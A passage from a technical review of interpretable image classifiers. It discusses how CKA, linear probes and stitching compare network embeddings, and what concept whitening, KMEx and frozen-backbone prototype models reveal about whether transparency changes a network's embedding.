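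| Grey beak, spotted wing | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Grey beak, plain wing | (0, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| **CKA with the original** | **1** | **1** | **0.78** | **0.71** |

For the original embedding, $X^{\top}X$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, so its norm is $\sqrt{8}$. A rotation leaves every dot product between birds unchanged, so CKA is $8/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{8}) = 1$. After the stretch, $Y^{\top}X$ has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and $Y^{\top}Y$ has 18 and 2, so CKA falls to $40/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{328}) \approx 0.78$.

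In the original embedding, neither number has a simple meaning. The first number is 0 both for the bird with a red beak and a spotted wing and for the bird with neither. After the rotation, the first number is positive exactly when the beak is red, and the second exactly when the wing is spotted. The rotation has made the embedding readable, but CKA shows no change. CKA would also show no change from the rotation step in concept whitening, a method that aligns a layer's axes with chosen concepts.

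The last two columns show another weakness of CKA, which gives nearly the same score to stretching an axis and removing one. Stretching an axis loses no information, since a later layer can divide by three, but removing it makes two birds with opposite traits indistinguishable.

Kornblith and colleagues had good reasons for wanting a similarity measure that ignores rotation. The order of a network's units is arbitrary, and when the initial random weights favour no direction, training is as likely to produce an embedding as a rotated copy of it. Whether such a measure suits a transparent model depends on the model's design. ProtoPNet uses only distances, so rotating the patch embeddings and the prototypes together would not change its similarity scores. PIP-Net and concept bottleneck models treat individual numbers as scores, so a rotation would make their explanations invalid.

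For models of the second sort, it makes more sense to match units one by one. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a measure that ignores the order of the units but is sensitive to rotation. In the bird example, each original number has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match after the rotation. Khosla and Williams also found that individual units in the deep layers of separate networks match better than chance, so the axes of an opaque network are not entirely arbitrary.

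### Low and high scores that mislead

CKA can be low even when two networks contain the same information and compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA between such networks can approach zero just because they duplicate different features. Suppose one network stores the first number of the bird embedding nine times and the second number once, and the other does the reverse. Nine copies of a number have the same effect on dot products as stretching its axis threefold, so the networks' CKA is only 0.22. Their later layers could still average the copies and make identical predictions.

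CKA can also be high for unrelated embeddings. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected by chance grows with the embedding length $d$ relative to the number of inputs $n$. For embeddings of independent random numbers, it is about $d/(n+d)$. With 512 numbers per embedding, two unrelated networks would score around 0.5 on 512 photographs and 0.09 on 5,000. Correlations between the numbers in real embeddings lower this baseline but don't remove it. Averaging over many small samples doesn't help either, since Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They propose a related distance that does have one.

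To correct for chance similarity, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one network's rows, so that each photograph's embedding is paired with the other network's embedding of a different photograph, and recompute the score each time. They count a similarity as zero unless it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. If researchers search many pairs of layers for the best match, they must run the same search on the shuffled data, because the highest of many chance scores will be well above the average.

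This correction removed most of the reported convergence between the embeddings of large image and language networks, as measured by global measures such as CKA. The networks still shared nearest neighbours but differed in the distances between them. For prototype models, shared neighbours are arguably more relevant because they affect which patches users see as matches.

### Linear probes

Researchers can test whether an embedding contains particular information by freezing the network and training a linear probe, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers that predicts a property such as beak colour. In the bird example, probes can recover both traits perfectly from the original, rotated and stretched embeddings. With the second axis removed, a probe for either trait gets at most three of the four birds right. Probes therefore detect this loss, which CKA barely distinguished from a harmless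 stretch.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, however. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise by measuring information relative to a family of permitted readers, such as all linear probes:

$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

Here $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that a reader in the family can achieve when predicting a property from the embedding, and $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest it can achieve without the embedding. In the original embedding, the two birds with exactly one of the two traits lie on the horizontal axis, and no straight line separates them from the two on the vertical axis. The embedding therefore gives a linear probe 0 bits of usable information about whether a bird has exactly one trait, while a reader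 that can draw curved boundaries gets the full 1 bit.

Most transparent models end in a weighted sum, so a linear probe is a sensible way to examine their embeddings. But probes test only for properties that someone has labeled, and a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property in its predictions.

### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can use the embedding of another. Researchers cut both networks at some layer and join the first part of network A to the last part of network B with a small linear layer. They train only this linear layer to classify images. When the combined network is about as accurate as the original B, many researchers have concluded that A and B capture similar information.

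Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this conclusion doesn't follow. They trained one network on grey images of handwritten digits and another on plain patches of ten colours, one per class. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the joining layer on the patches. The digit network had been 99.0% accurate on digits, and the combined network was 100% accurate on colours wherever they joined the two, although the patches contained no information about shape. The joining layer only had to move ten clusters to where the digit network represented the ten digits, and ten clusters of random noise worked as well. By this test, a network that identifies birds by their plumage could pass as equivalent to one that uses their shape.

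Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested stitching by joining layers of a network to layers of the same network. Every layer should be most similar to itself, but stitching gave this result for only 64% of the layers in a ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer, while CKA gave it every time. They attribute the failures to the joining layer, which can reach high accuracy by producing embeddings unlike any that the later layers normally receive. When they trained the joining layer to reproduce network B's own embedding, every layer was most similar to itself.

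The harder check is to match each layer to its counterpart in a network trained from a different random initialization. CKA correctly matched 96% of layers in the ResNets but only 35% in the transformers. The result for transformers is a reason for caution about the most accurate recent prototype models, which have transformer backbones.

There are several ways to make stitching stricter:

- Almudévar and Ortega argue for stitching in both directions, since A may contain everything B needs while B has discarded something A needs.
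- *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests also stitching from an untrained network, to measure how much the joining layer learns on its own.
- Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, start with random noise and adjust it until network A gives it almost the same embedding as a real photograph. They then train the joining layer on these synthetic images to imitate B. If A responds only to colour and B to shape, B will treat the photograph and its synthetic twin differently, and the stitched network won't learn to imitate B on real photographs.

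### Comparing concepts and relevance maps

None of these scores identifies what one network has learned that the other hasn't. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare networks one concept at a time. They cut the photographs of a class into patches and decompose the first network's patch embeddings into ten concepts, each with a strength for every patch. They then train a sparse linear model to predict these strengths from the second network's embedding. A high correlation between the predicted and actual strengths means the second network contains the concept too.

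Researchers tested the method by adding a pink square to bird photographs. One network learned that the square indicated a common eider, and another learned to ignore it. The similarity score for the pink-square concept was about 0, while two other eider concepts still matched well. Among ordinary networks, they found that a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting barbells that a vision transformer couldn't reproduce. The closest approximation from the transformer's embedding responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people.

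The results depend on how researchers extract the concepts, whether with a decomposition like this one or with a sparse autoencoder. Increasing the number of concepts from ten to twenty, for example, disproportionately added dissimilar ones. In *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), the same researchers skip concept extraction and search directly for groups of images that are close together in one embedding but not in the other. They rank each image's neighbours and give most weight to changes near the top, so a neighbour that drops from 1st to 101st place counts far more than one that drops from 500th to 600th.

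One test used a post-hoc concept bottleneck model for CUB-200-2011, with its 112 concept scores as the embedding. It compared the full model with a copy that lacked the score for spotted wings. The new method displayed one group of images in which the copy mixed spotted and plain wings, and another in which the full model kept spotted wings together. A standard decomposition produced indistinguishable pictures for the two models. The new method can also first apply the linear transformation that maximizes the two embeddings' CKA, so that the groups it finds don't merely reflect a different arrangement of the same information. People still have to work out what the images in a group have in common.

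Relevance maps are a poor substitute for these methods. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that the maps often leave unclear what a network is responding to. Two networks could highlight the same wing, one because of its colour and the other because of its pattern. Different maps don't prove that the embeddings differ either, since the final weights also affect the map. For example, an opaque classifier and a post-hoc concept bottleneck model built on it share an embedding but can produce different maps.

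### Two opaque networks as a control

Suppose a prototype network and an opaque network have a CKA of 0.85. Interpreting that score requires a baseline, which is the CKA between two opaque networks that differ only in their random initialization. If the baseline is also 0.85, there is no sign that the prototypes changed the embedding. A difference can count as an effect of transparency only if it is larger than the difference between the two opaque networks.

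Kondapaneni and colleagues' bird experiments show how much this control matters. The researchers took two vision transformers, pretrained with methods called DINO and MAE, and trained both further on bird photographs. The average concept similarity between the DINO and MAE networks was 0.80, but two DINO networks with different random seeds scored only 0.89, so the pretraining method can explain a drop of 0.09 at most. The experiment didn't compare two MAE networks, and if these vary more among themselves than DINO networks do, part of the 0.09 is also random variation.

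A fair test of transparency therefore needs several opaque networks (O) and several transparent ones (T). If $S$ is the average similarity over pairs of separately trained networks, the relevant quantity is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{OO} + S_{TT}) - S_{OT}.$$

With CKA, the expected value of $\Delta$ is zero when both kinds of network have the same average pattern of similarities between inputs, no matter how much individual networks vary.

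The networks must also match in everything except transparency, and the easiest mistake is to pretrain them differently. When Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on birds with different seeds, the networks learned highly similar concepts. Leaving 169 classes of waterbirds out of one network's training made only a slight difference, but pretraining one network on ImageNet made the largest difference of any change they tried. A prototype network pretrained on iNaturalist would probably differ from an opaque network pretrained on ImageNet even if the prototypes had no effect.

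The length of training can also change a network's embedding. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained networks for up to 4,000 passes through the data and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different points in training. In some layers, the embedding changed markedly when the network began to memorise unusual or mislabelled examples, and again once it fitted the training data perfectly. ProtoPNet's repeated training stages could therefore produce a different embedding because they last longer, unless the opaque network trains for just as long.

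## Does building a model to be transparent change its embedding?

Building a model to be transparent can change its embedding. Concept whitening does this by design, aligning the embedding with chosen concepts, which changes what each dimension represents and the distances between images. The evidence that prototype networks such as ProtoPNet change the embedding is much weaker. There seems to be no published CKA comparison of a prototype network with its opaque counterpart. Some transparent models also keep an opaque network's embedding unchanged and are about as accurate as that network.

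### Why ordinary training might not separate concepts

Ordinary training rewards correct labels and ignores concepts. Suppose a network turns a photograph into an embedding $a$ and calculates the class scores as $Va$, where $V$ holds the final weights. For any invertible matrix $M$, the embedding $Ma$ combined with the weights $VM^{-1}$ gives exactly the same scores:

$$(VM^{-1})(Ma) = Va$$

If two embeddings lead to the same predictions, the penalty for wrong classifications is the same for both. It therefore can't favour an embedding that puts beak colour on its own axis over one that mixes it with wing pattern and background. Other influences on training, such as penalties on large weights, may favour some embeddings over others, but they contain no information about beaks either.

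In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) make a related argument against methods that search a trained network for concepts. These methods usually fit a direction in embedding space, the concept vector, to examples of a concept such as "airplane". This works only if the examples occupy an easily separated region of that space. Nobody built the space to have this property, so Chen, Bei and Rudin see "no reason to believe it holds".

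"Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" describes two ways in which using directions in the embedding space to represent concepts could fail. If all the embeddings lie far from the origin on the same side, the directions towards airplanes and towards beds will be almost parallel. Subtracting the average embedding fixes this. But if the embeddings form a long, thin cloud, airplanes and beds at the same end will still lie in similar directions, even when the two groups don't overlap. The paper proposes giving the space a better shape during training.

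The argument shows only that separation is not guaranteed. Concepts might still separate as a by-product of ordinary training. For example, if beak colour helps distinguish species, training on species labels will favour embeddings that record it somewhere.

### How concept whitening works

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which centre each number in the embedding on zero and give all the numbers the same spread, but leave them correlated. Chen, Bei and Rudin replace one of these layers with a module that centres the embedding, decorrelates it and then rotates it. The first two steps together are called whitening:

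$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $z$ is an embedding, $\mu$ is the average embedding, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each number in the embedding varies and how closely each pair varies together. After whitening, every number has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Many matrices $W$ satisfy the condition, because rotating a whitened embedding leaves it whitened.

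The last step uses this freedom. For each of $k$ concepts, the researchers collect a set $X_{c_j}$ of $n_j$ example images. They then look for perpendicular axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that solve

$$\max_{Q}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_{c_j}} q_j^{\top}\,\psi(f(x)) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^{\top}Q = I,$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and the axes are columns of the matrix $Q$. The objective makes the average airplane score as high as possible on the airplane axis, the average bed on the bed axis, and so on. The constraint permits only rotations and reflections, so the whitening survives.

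A made-up example with two numbers per photograph shows the effect of each step:

| Step | Airplane | Bed | Street | Beach | Cosine similarity of airplane and bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 1) | (5, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0.92 |
| Centred | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | 0.80 |
| Whitened | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| Rotated | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) | (0, −1.41) | (−1.41, 0) | 0 |

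The airplane and the bed start out in nearly the same direction from the origin and end up on separate axes. Linear CKA between the first and last rows is 0.78 because whitening changes the relative distances. A linear probe would still do equally well on all four rows, because every step can be reversed exactly. Even in the first row, where their similarity is 0.92, it could tell the airplane from the bed by the sign of the second number. Applied to a finished network, these steps would therefore change the coordinates and distances without adding or removing information.

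Any further change has to come from training the network with the module in place. Chen, Bei and Rudin train the network on its ordinary task with the rotation fixed. After every 20 batches, they adjust only the rotation, using the concept examples to set the direction of the axes. The backbone learns from the ordinary labels, so the concept examples never change it directly.

### What concept whitening changed in practice

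The main experiments used networks that recognise scenes such as bedrooms and airfields, from the Places365 dataset. The concept examples were objects cut out of photographs in another dataset, MS COCO. For seven concepts at the 16th layer of a ResNet-18, Chen, Bei and Rudin calculated the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts, and its ratio to the average similarity between images of the same concept:

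| Network | Similarity between concepts | Ratio to similarity within concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary, also trained to classify the concepts | about 0.74 | 0.85 |
| With concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

In the ordinary network, the embedding of an airplane image was almost as similar to that of a bed as to that of another airplane. With concept whitening, the embeddings of different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

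Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough estimate of the similarity within concepts, which also fell, from about 0.8 to about 0.14. Even two images of airplanes had much less similar embeddings than before, so much of the effect is that embeddings spread out in general. Once whitening has made the embeddings vary equally along all 512 axes of the layer, most pairs are close to perpendicular, whatever the images show. The fall in the ratio is better evidence that the concepts separated, because the ratio compares similarity between concepts with similarity within them.

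The concept examples probably contributed little to this result, because they affect only the rotation, which doesn't change the cosine similarity of two embeddings. That leaves whitening and the extra training, neither of which uses concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin describe the whitening step as crucial. Whitening the finished opaque network's embedding without further training would be an informative control. If the ratio also fell to about 0.35 there, the separation would not depend on training a transparent model.

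Training the network to classify the seven concepts barely reduced the similarity between them, as the second row of the table shows. Chen, Bei and Rudin conclude that being able to distinguish concepts doesn't make them perpendicular. The result also complicates the case for perpendicular concepts, because it means a network can distinguish concepts that aren't perpendicular, as in the first row of the made-up example. High cosine similarity is a problem for someone who reads meaning into directions from the origin, but it doesn't prove that the network has mixed the concepts up.

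A separate test measured the purity of each concept's axis by its AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random image of something else. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In a network with three concepts, the AUC at the 16th layer was 0.993 for airplanes, 0.966 for people and 0.906 for beds. At the second layer, it was lower, at 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692 respectively. Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the whitened axes generally scored higher than the best single unit in an opaque network, and higher than concept vectors that two post-hoc methods fitted to an opaque network.

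This is the closest thing to a linear-probe comparison between a transparent and an opaque network, but it was uneven. Chen, Bei and Rudin fitted each concept vector to distinguish one kind of object from random scenes, then tested whether it could distinguish that object from 79 other kinds. A vector that mostly detected close-ups of single objects would do well on the first task and badly on the second. The whitened axes had to be perpendicular to those of six other objects, which made them better suited to the test. Some of their advantage may come from this difference in training rather than from the embedding.

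An axis may also respond to something other than what its label names. At the second layer, the images that scored highest on the airplane axis were mostly white or grey objects against a blue background, and those that scored highest on the bed axis tended to have warm colours. Chen, Bei and Rudin treat this as a useful discovery about how networks build up concepts from layer to layer. But a user who saw only the label "airplane" would misread the axis.

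The module had little effect on accuracy. The researchers started with trained networks, swapped in the module and trained for one more pass through the data. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in a VGG-16 and 0.6 in a ResNet-18, and rose by 0.2 in both a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161. These averages come from networks with only three named concepts, so nearly all the axes were not assigned to any concept. Going from three concepts to nine in a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

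In a case study on recognising malignant skin lesions, the named concepts were "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". Chen, Bei and Rudin measured each axis's importance by shuffling its values among the images and recording how much the network's errors increased. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the 512 axes, but the most important axis was a free one, with no named concept. The images that scored highest on it suggested that it responded to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use in diagnosis. The named axes therefore covered only part of what the network relied on, but the free axis suggested lesion borders as a concept worth adding.

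### Pure scores on impure axes

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that even the named axes can carry information about other concepts. They trained a network with concept whitening to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. Two axes stood for "is a 1" and "is a 2", and the rest were free to capture "is a 3". The network met all the purity criteria of the original concept whitening paper, yet the researchers could predict any of the three concepts from any of the axes.

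One reason is that an axis in an image network holds a grid of values, one for each position in the image. The purity test reduces this grid to a single number, but the later layers receive the full grid, and its pattern can carry information that the single number doesn't. The other reason is that uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. For example, if $z$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $z$ and $z^2$ have zero correlation, even though $z$ determines $z^2$. Whitening removes correlations but not this kind of dependence.

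Removing correlations isn't always desirable either. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) show that many of the labelled attributes in CUB-200-2011 are highly correlated, so accurate scores for them would be correlated too. They propose judging a concept's score by whether it predicts other concepts better or worse than the true label does. Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledge the problem, using airplanes and sky as an example, and suggest decorrelating only between groups of related concepts.

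### KMEx: a readable final step on an unchanged embedding

If a readable model needed a new embedding, adding a readable final step to an old one should work badly. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, tried this with a method called KMEx, short for K-Means Explainer. They took a trained ResNet-34, removed its final layer and kept everything before it. For each class $c$, they then used k-means clustering to find a few prototypes that lie close to the embeddings of the training images. The algorithm assigns each image to the nearest prototype, moves each prototype to the average of its images, and repeats. This reduces

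$$\sum_{i\,:\,y_i = c}\;\min_{l}\,\lVert f(x_i) - p_{c,l}\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the class of training image $x_i$ and $p_{c,l}$ is prototype $l$ of class $c$. A new image gets the class of its nearest prototype, as in learning vector quantization. The prototypes are averages, so they don't coincide with real images as ProtoPNet's do after projection. The displayed picture is the training image nearest to the average.

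Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), sketches (QuickDraw) and faces labelled male or female (CelebA). They used 20 prototypes per class for the faces and five for everything else.

| Dataset | Opaque ResNet-34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.4% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
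| SVHN | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% |
| STL-10 | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| QuickDraw | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the opaque network's on every dataset. The two models had identical embeddings, so on these tasks, making the final step readable didn't require a new embedding. On MNIST, training the ResNet and adding the prototypes took 346 seconds in total, compared with 3,597 seconds for ProtoPNet.

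The result makes sense given how the opaque network classifies. Its final layer can separate the classes with a weighted sum only if each class's embeddings already lie more or less together and apart from the others. ProtoPNet's cluster and separation loss terms promote the same arrangement, but ordinary training can evidently produce enough of it for nearest-prototype classification to work.

But these clusters correspond to classes, while the claim behind concept whitening is about concepts. Even if an image's nearest prototype is from the class "bird", the embedding may not separate beaks from sky. In one STL-10 example, the regions that matched a bird prototype included the head, beak, eyes and some of the sky.

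KMEx was also less accurate with image patches than with whole images. On an earlier and smaller version of the bird dataset, the opaque network reached 78.6% accuracy and KMEx with whole images reached 78.4%. KMEx's accuracy dropped to 70.0% when Gautam and colleagues built prototypes from the 49 patches of each photograph. They call this version naive and the results preliminary. Every patch had one vote, so a patch of sky or branch counted as much as the head, whereas ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype. This voting rule, rather than a lack of information in the patch embeddings, could explain the drop. ProtoQuant, which also leaves its backbone unchanged, used patches and came within two points of an ordinary network's accuracy on birds.

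### Do different relevance maps mean different embeddings?

Gautam and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that other transparent models, unlike KMEx, have "drastically different learned representation spaces and local explanations". The second half of the claim rests on relevance maps. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts with the network's prediction and distributes it backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. They scaled each map to add up to 1 and measured its divergence from the opaque network's map of the same image:

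$$D = \sum_{u} r(u)\,\log\frac{r(u)}{r_0(u)}$$

Here $r(u)$ is the relevance of pixel $u$ in the transparent model and $r_0(u)$ is its relevance in the opaque network. The divergence is zero only if the two maps are identical. If the opaque network's relevance were spread evenly over the whole picture, the divergence would be 0.69 for a transparent model whose relevance was spread evenly over half the picture, and 2.30 for one whose relevance was spread evenly over a tenth.

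| Dataset | KMEx | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.130 | 0.749 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.105 | 1.071 |
| SVHN | 0.115 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.117 | 0.896 |
| STL-10 | 0.461 | 2.598 |
| QuickDraw | 0.088 | 0.898 |
| CelebA | 0.717 | 4.785 |

KMEx replaces only the final step of the opaque network, so its scores show how much that change alone can alter the maps. These scores are 10% to 18% of ProtoPNet's. The obvious explanation for the rest is that training with prototypes changes what ProtoPNet's backbone computes.

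That explanation may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the two models also differ in their final step. ProtoPNet converts distances into logarithmic similarities and then takes a weighted sum, which might alter the maps more than KMEx's nearest-prototype rule does. The difference between their scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone. Isolating it would require adding ProtoPNet's final layers to the frozen opaque backbone and measuring the divergence again.

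The comparison also lacks a control for random variation. KMEx uses the reference network itself, while ProtoPNet's backbone comes from a separate training run, and Gautam and colleagues don't report how far the maps of two separately trained ResNets diverge. All their ResNets started from the same pretrained weights, which should make separate runs more alike than runs from random weights, but the score for two such runs would still not be zero. The training schedules also differed: the opaque network trained for 10 or 30 passes through the data, depending on the dataset, and ProtoPNet trained for 15 or 35, with extra adjustments to its last layer.

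Even a fair comparison of maps wouldn't show how similar the embeddings are. For SVHN, ProtoVAE, another transparent model in the study, used a completely different backbone from the opaque ResNet, yet its maps diverged from the ResNet's by only 0.431. ProtoPNet's maps diverged by 0.906, more than twice as much, although its backbone was the same type as the ResNet's. CKA can reveal similarities between networks that look quite different, and Kornblith and colleagues found that it identifies corresponding layers even across architectures. ProtoPNet's maps could therefore differ greatly from the ResNet's while the two embeddings arranged the images in much the same way.

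The study also used a modified ProtoPNet. Gautam and colleagues averaged each image's patch embeddings and compared whole images with whole-image prototypes, so that all the models would work at the same level. The standard version pulls individual patches towards part prototypes, which could change the embedding more, or differently, but the results provide little evidence about whether it does.

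In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues applied k-means to the embeddings that the other transparent models had learned, mainly to see whether it would find more varied prototypes. They counted how many of CelebA's 40 labeled attributes appeared in the training images nearest to the prototypes. For ProtoPNet's own prototypes, the count leveled off at 32, even as prototypes were added. With k-means prototypes, the count kept rising in both ProtoPNet's embedding and the opaque network's.

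ProtoPNet's embedding thus contained more variety than its prototypes displayed, and the choice of prototypes limited what was shown. The two embeddings may therefore differ less than the maps suggest, but this is weak evidence, because almost any growing selection of varied faces would cover more attributes. Fitting a linear probe for each attribute to both embeddings would be a much better test.

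The claim that prototype training produces a distinctive embedding is plausible but untested. Testing it would not be difficult. Researchers would need to compare several ordinary networks with several matched ProtoPNets, using CKA to measure the distances between their embeddings and linear probes to check for attributes such as beak shape.

### Prototype models on frozen backbones

Since 2025, several research groups have built transparent models on frozen backbones, usually vision transformers trained on large numbers of unlabelled images. DINOv2 has become a common choice. *Tell me why* (2025) describes ProtoFM, a prototype model that keeps its backbone frozen and trains only about 1.3 million parameters on top. With DINOv2, it classified car models more accurately than a linear probe on the same backbone. The probe's result came from the original DINOv2 publication, so the two may have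 differed in more than their final steps. Still, the comparison is evidence that a readable model can be accurate without retraining its backbone.

The best-controlled comparison is in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, because all its classifiers use the same frozen embeddings. The method finds prototypes for normal and abnormal tissue in images of the digestive tract. It then describes each patch's similarity to them as low, medium or high, and classifies the patch with rules such as "if it is highly similar to this abnormal prototype and not very similar to that normal one, it is abnormal". One dataset, KID, produced 35 rules, none with more than six conditions. The researchers tried two versions of the same backbone, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on GastroNet-5M, a collection of images of the digestive tract:

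| Task | Pretraining | Rules | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images, KID (AUC) | GastroNet-5M | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Abnormal images, Kvasir-v2 (AUC) | GastroNet-5M | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Outlining polyps (Dice score) | GastroNet-5M | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and actual area of a polyp, from 0 to 1. The readable rules lowered the score by at most 0.03 on any task with medical pretraining, and by 0.03 to 0.08 with general pretraining. The embedding therefore affects how well a readable final step performs, but the improvement here came from pretraining on more relevant images, without any training objective for transparency.

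Other designs leave the backbone's weights unchanged but still change the embedding used for prediction. *DINO-QPM* (2026) describes DINOv2's embeddings as powerful but entangled, which is close to the original argument for concept whitening. It trains a small adapter network to turn them into a sparse set of features shared between classes, and bases the prediction on those features. It reports better accuracy and explanation quality than earlier interpretable methods on such backbones. The original embeddings may be entangled, but these results don't establish that, because a trained adapter can also improve results simply by fitting the new task.

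*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) changes a pretrained transformer's embeddings but keeps its original weights. It first finds part prototypes for each class in the original embeddings, then inserts extra blocks into the transformer. Some of the blocks' weights start at zero, so the blocks initially pass their input through unchanged. Training adjusts the blocks and the weight of each prototype, but not the prototypes themselves. One training penalty pulls each patch's embedding towards its assigned prototype and away from the class's other prototypes.

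The stated aim is to adapt the features without disturbing the backbone's well-structured latent space. If that space is already well structured, there is less reason to reshape it from scratch. But the extra blocks do change the patch embeddings, so a model described as "frozen" may not use the opaque network's embedding in its final step.

Frozen embeddings also don't suit every task or method. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) adapted a method that clusters the patches of a pretrained vision transformer and applied it to a strong pretrained network for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The adapted method performed poorly, and with little data it failed to converge.

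Their own model, ProtoSSL, learns the backbone and 1,000 prototypes together from unlabelled recordings. The training objective uses only each recording's similarities to the prototypes, and favours similar patterns for recordings from the same patient. The researchers then assign prototypes to diagnoses and replace each one with the embedding of a real segment. The backbone can stay frozen from then on, but prototypes shaped its embedding from the start, unlike that of an ordinary opaque backbone.

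Song and colleagues compared ProtoSSL with a frozen backbone to a prototype model trained from scratch on each of six labelled datasets. The frozen version's AUC was higher on two datasets, by at most 0.005, and lower on the other four, by 0.013 to 0.019. Training the backbone as well raised ProtoSSL's AUC on all six datasets, by 0.007 to 0.039, so that it exceeded that of the model trained from scratch on every one. Adapting the embedding to a particular task was therefore useful, though not essential.

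Medical students nevertheless preferred the frozen prototypes. On one of the datasets where the frozen version was less accurate, seven final-year students judged 91.4% of its prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the model trained from scratch. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels selects patterns that help with classification but are less typical of the condition. Extra data could also account for some of the difference, because the frozen version had learned from a large additional collection of recordings, and the students didn't rate a model that had learned from the same collection with labels.

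## Do opaque networks already contain concepts that people can understand?

Opaque networks seem to contain many concepts that people can understand, but researchers disagree about how the networks store these concepts and how much of a prediction the concepts account for. The results of KMEx and ProtoQuant suggest that an opaque embedding already groups images usefully, but these groups may not match any human concept. For example, a network could tell two sparrows apart by a fine texture that birders have no word for.

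### What it takes to represent a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A part of a network represents a concept if it meets two criteria:

- **Coactivation:** the part becomes active when the input contains an instance of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or changing the part removes or changes the role of the concept in the prediction.

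The part can be a single unit or a combination of units. Suppose a unit in a bird classifier activates whenever a photograph shows a wing. If switching it off doesn't change how the network classifies birds with different wings, the unit meets only the first criterion.

Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but finds only weak evidence that they store each human concept in its own unit. A network could represent wings without having a "wing unit".

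### Matching single units to labelled concepts

Activation maximisation is one way to look for a unit's concept. Researchers start with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to make the unit more active, using the same kind of gradient calculation that normally adjusts a network's weights. They then decide what the resulting picture resembles. For one unit of an image classifier, three runs with slightly different settings produced pictures resembling cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees.

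Freiesleben objects that the generated picture depends heavily on the starting image and the random seed, and that people tend to see familiar things in strange pictures. The pictures also don't show what happens when someone removes the unit. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) give the example of a picture with wing-like shapes, which may also contain small patterns that people overlook but that activate the unit just as strongly.

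Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this judgement with a measurement. It uses photographs in which people have outlined instances of each concept, such as every visible head. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, give the score as

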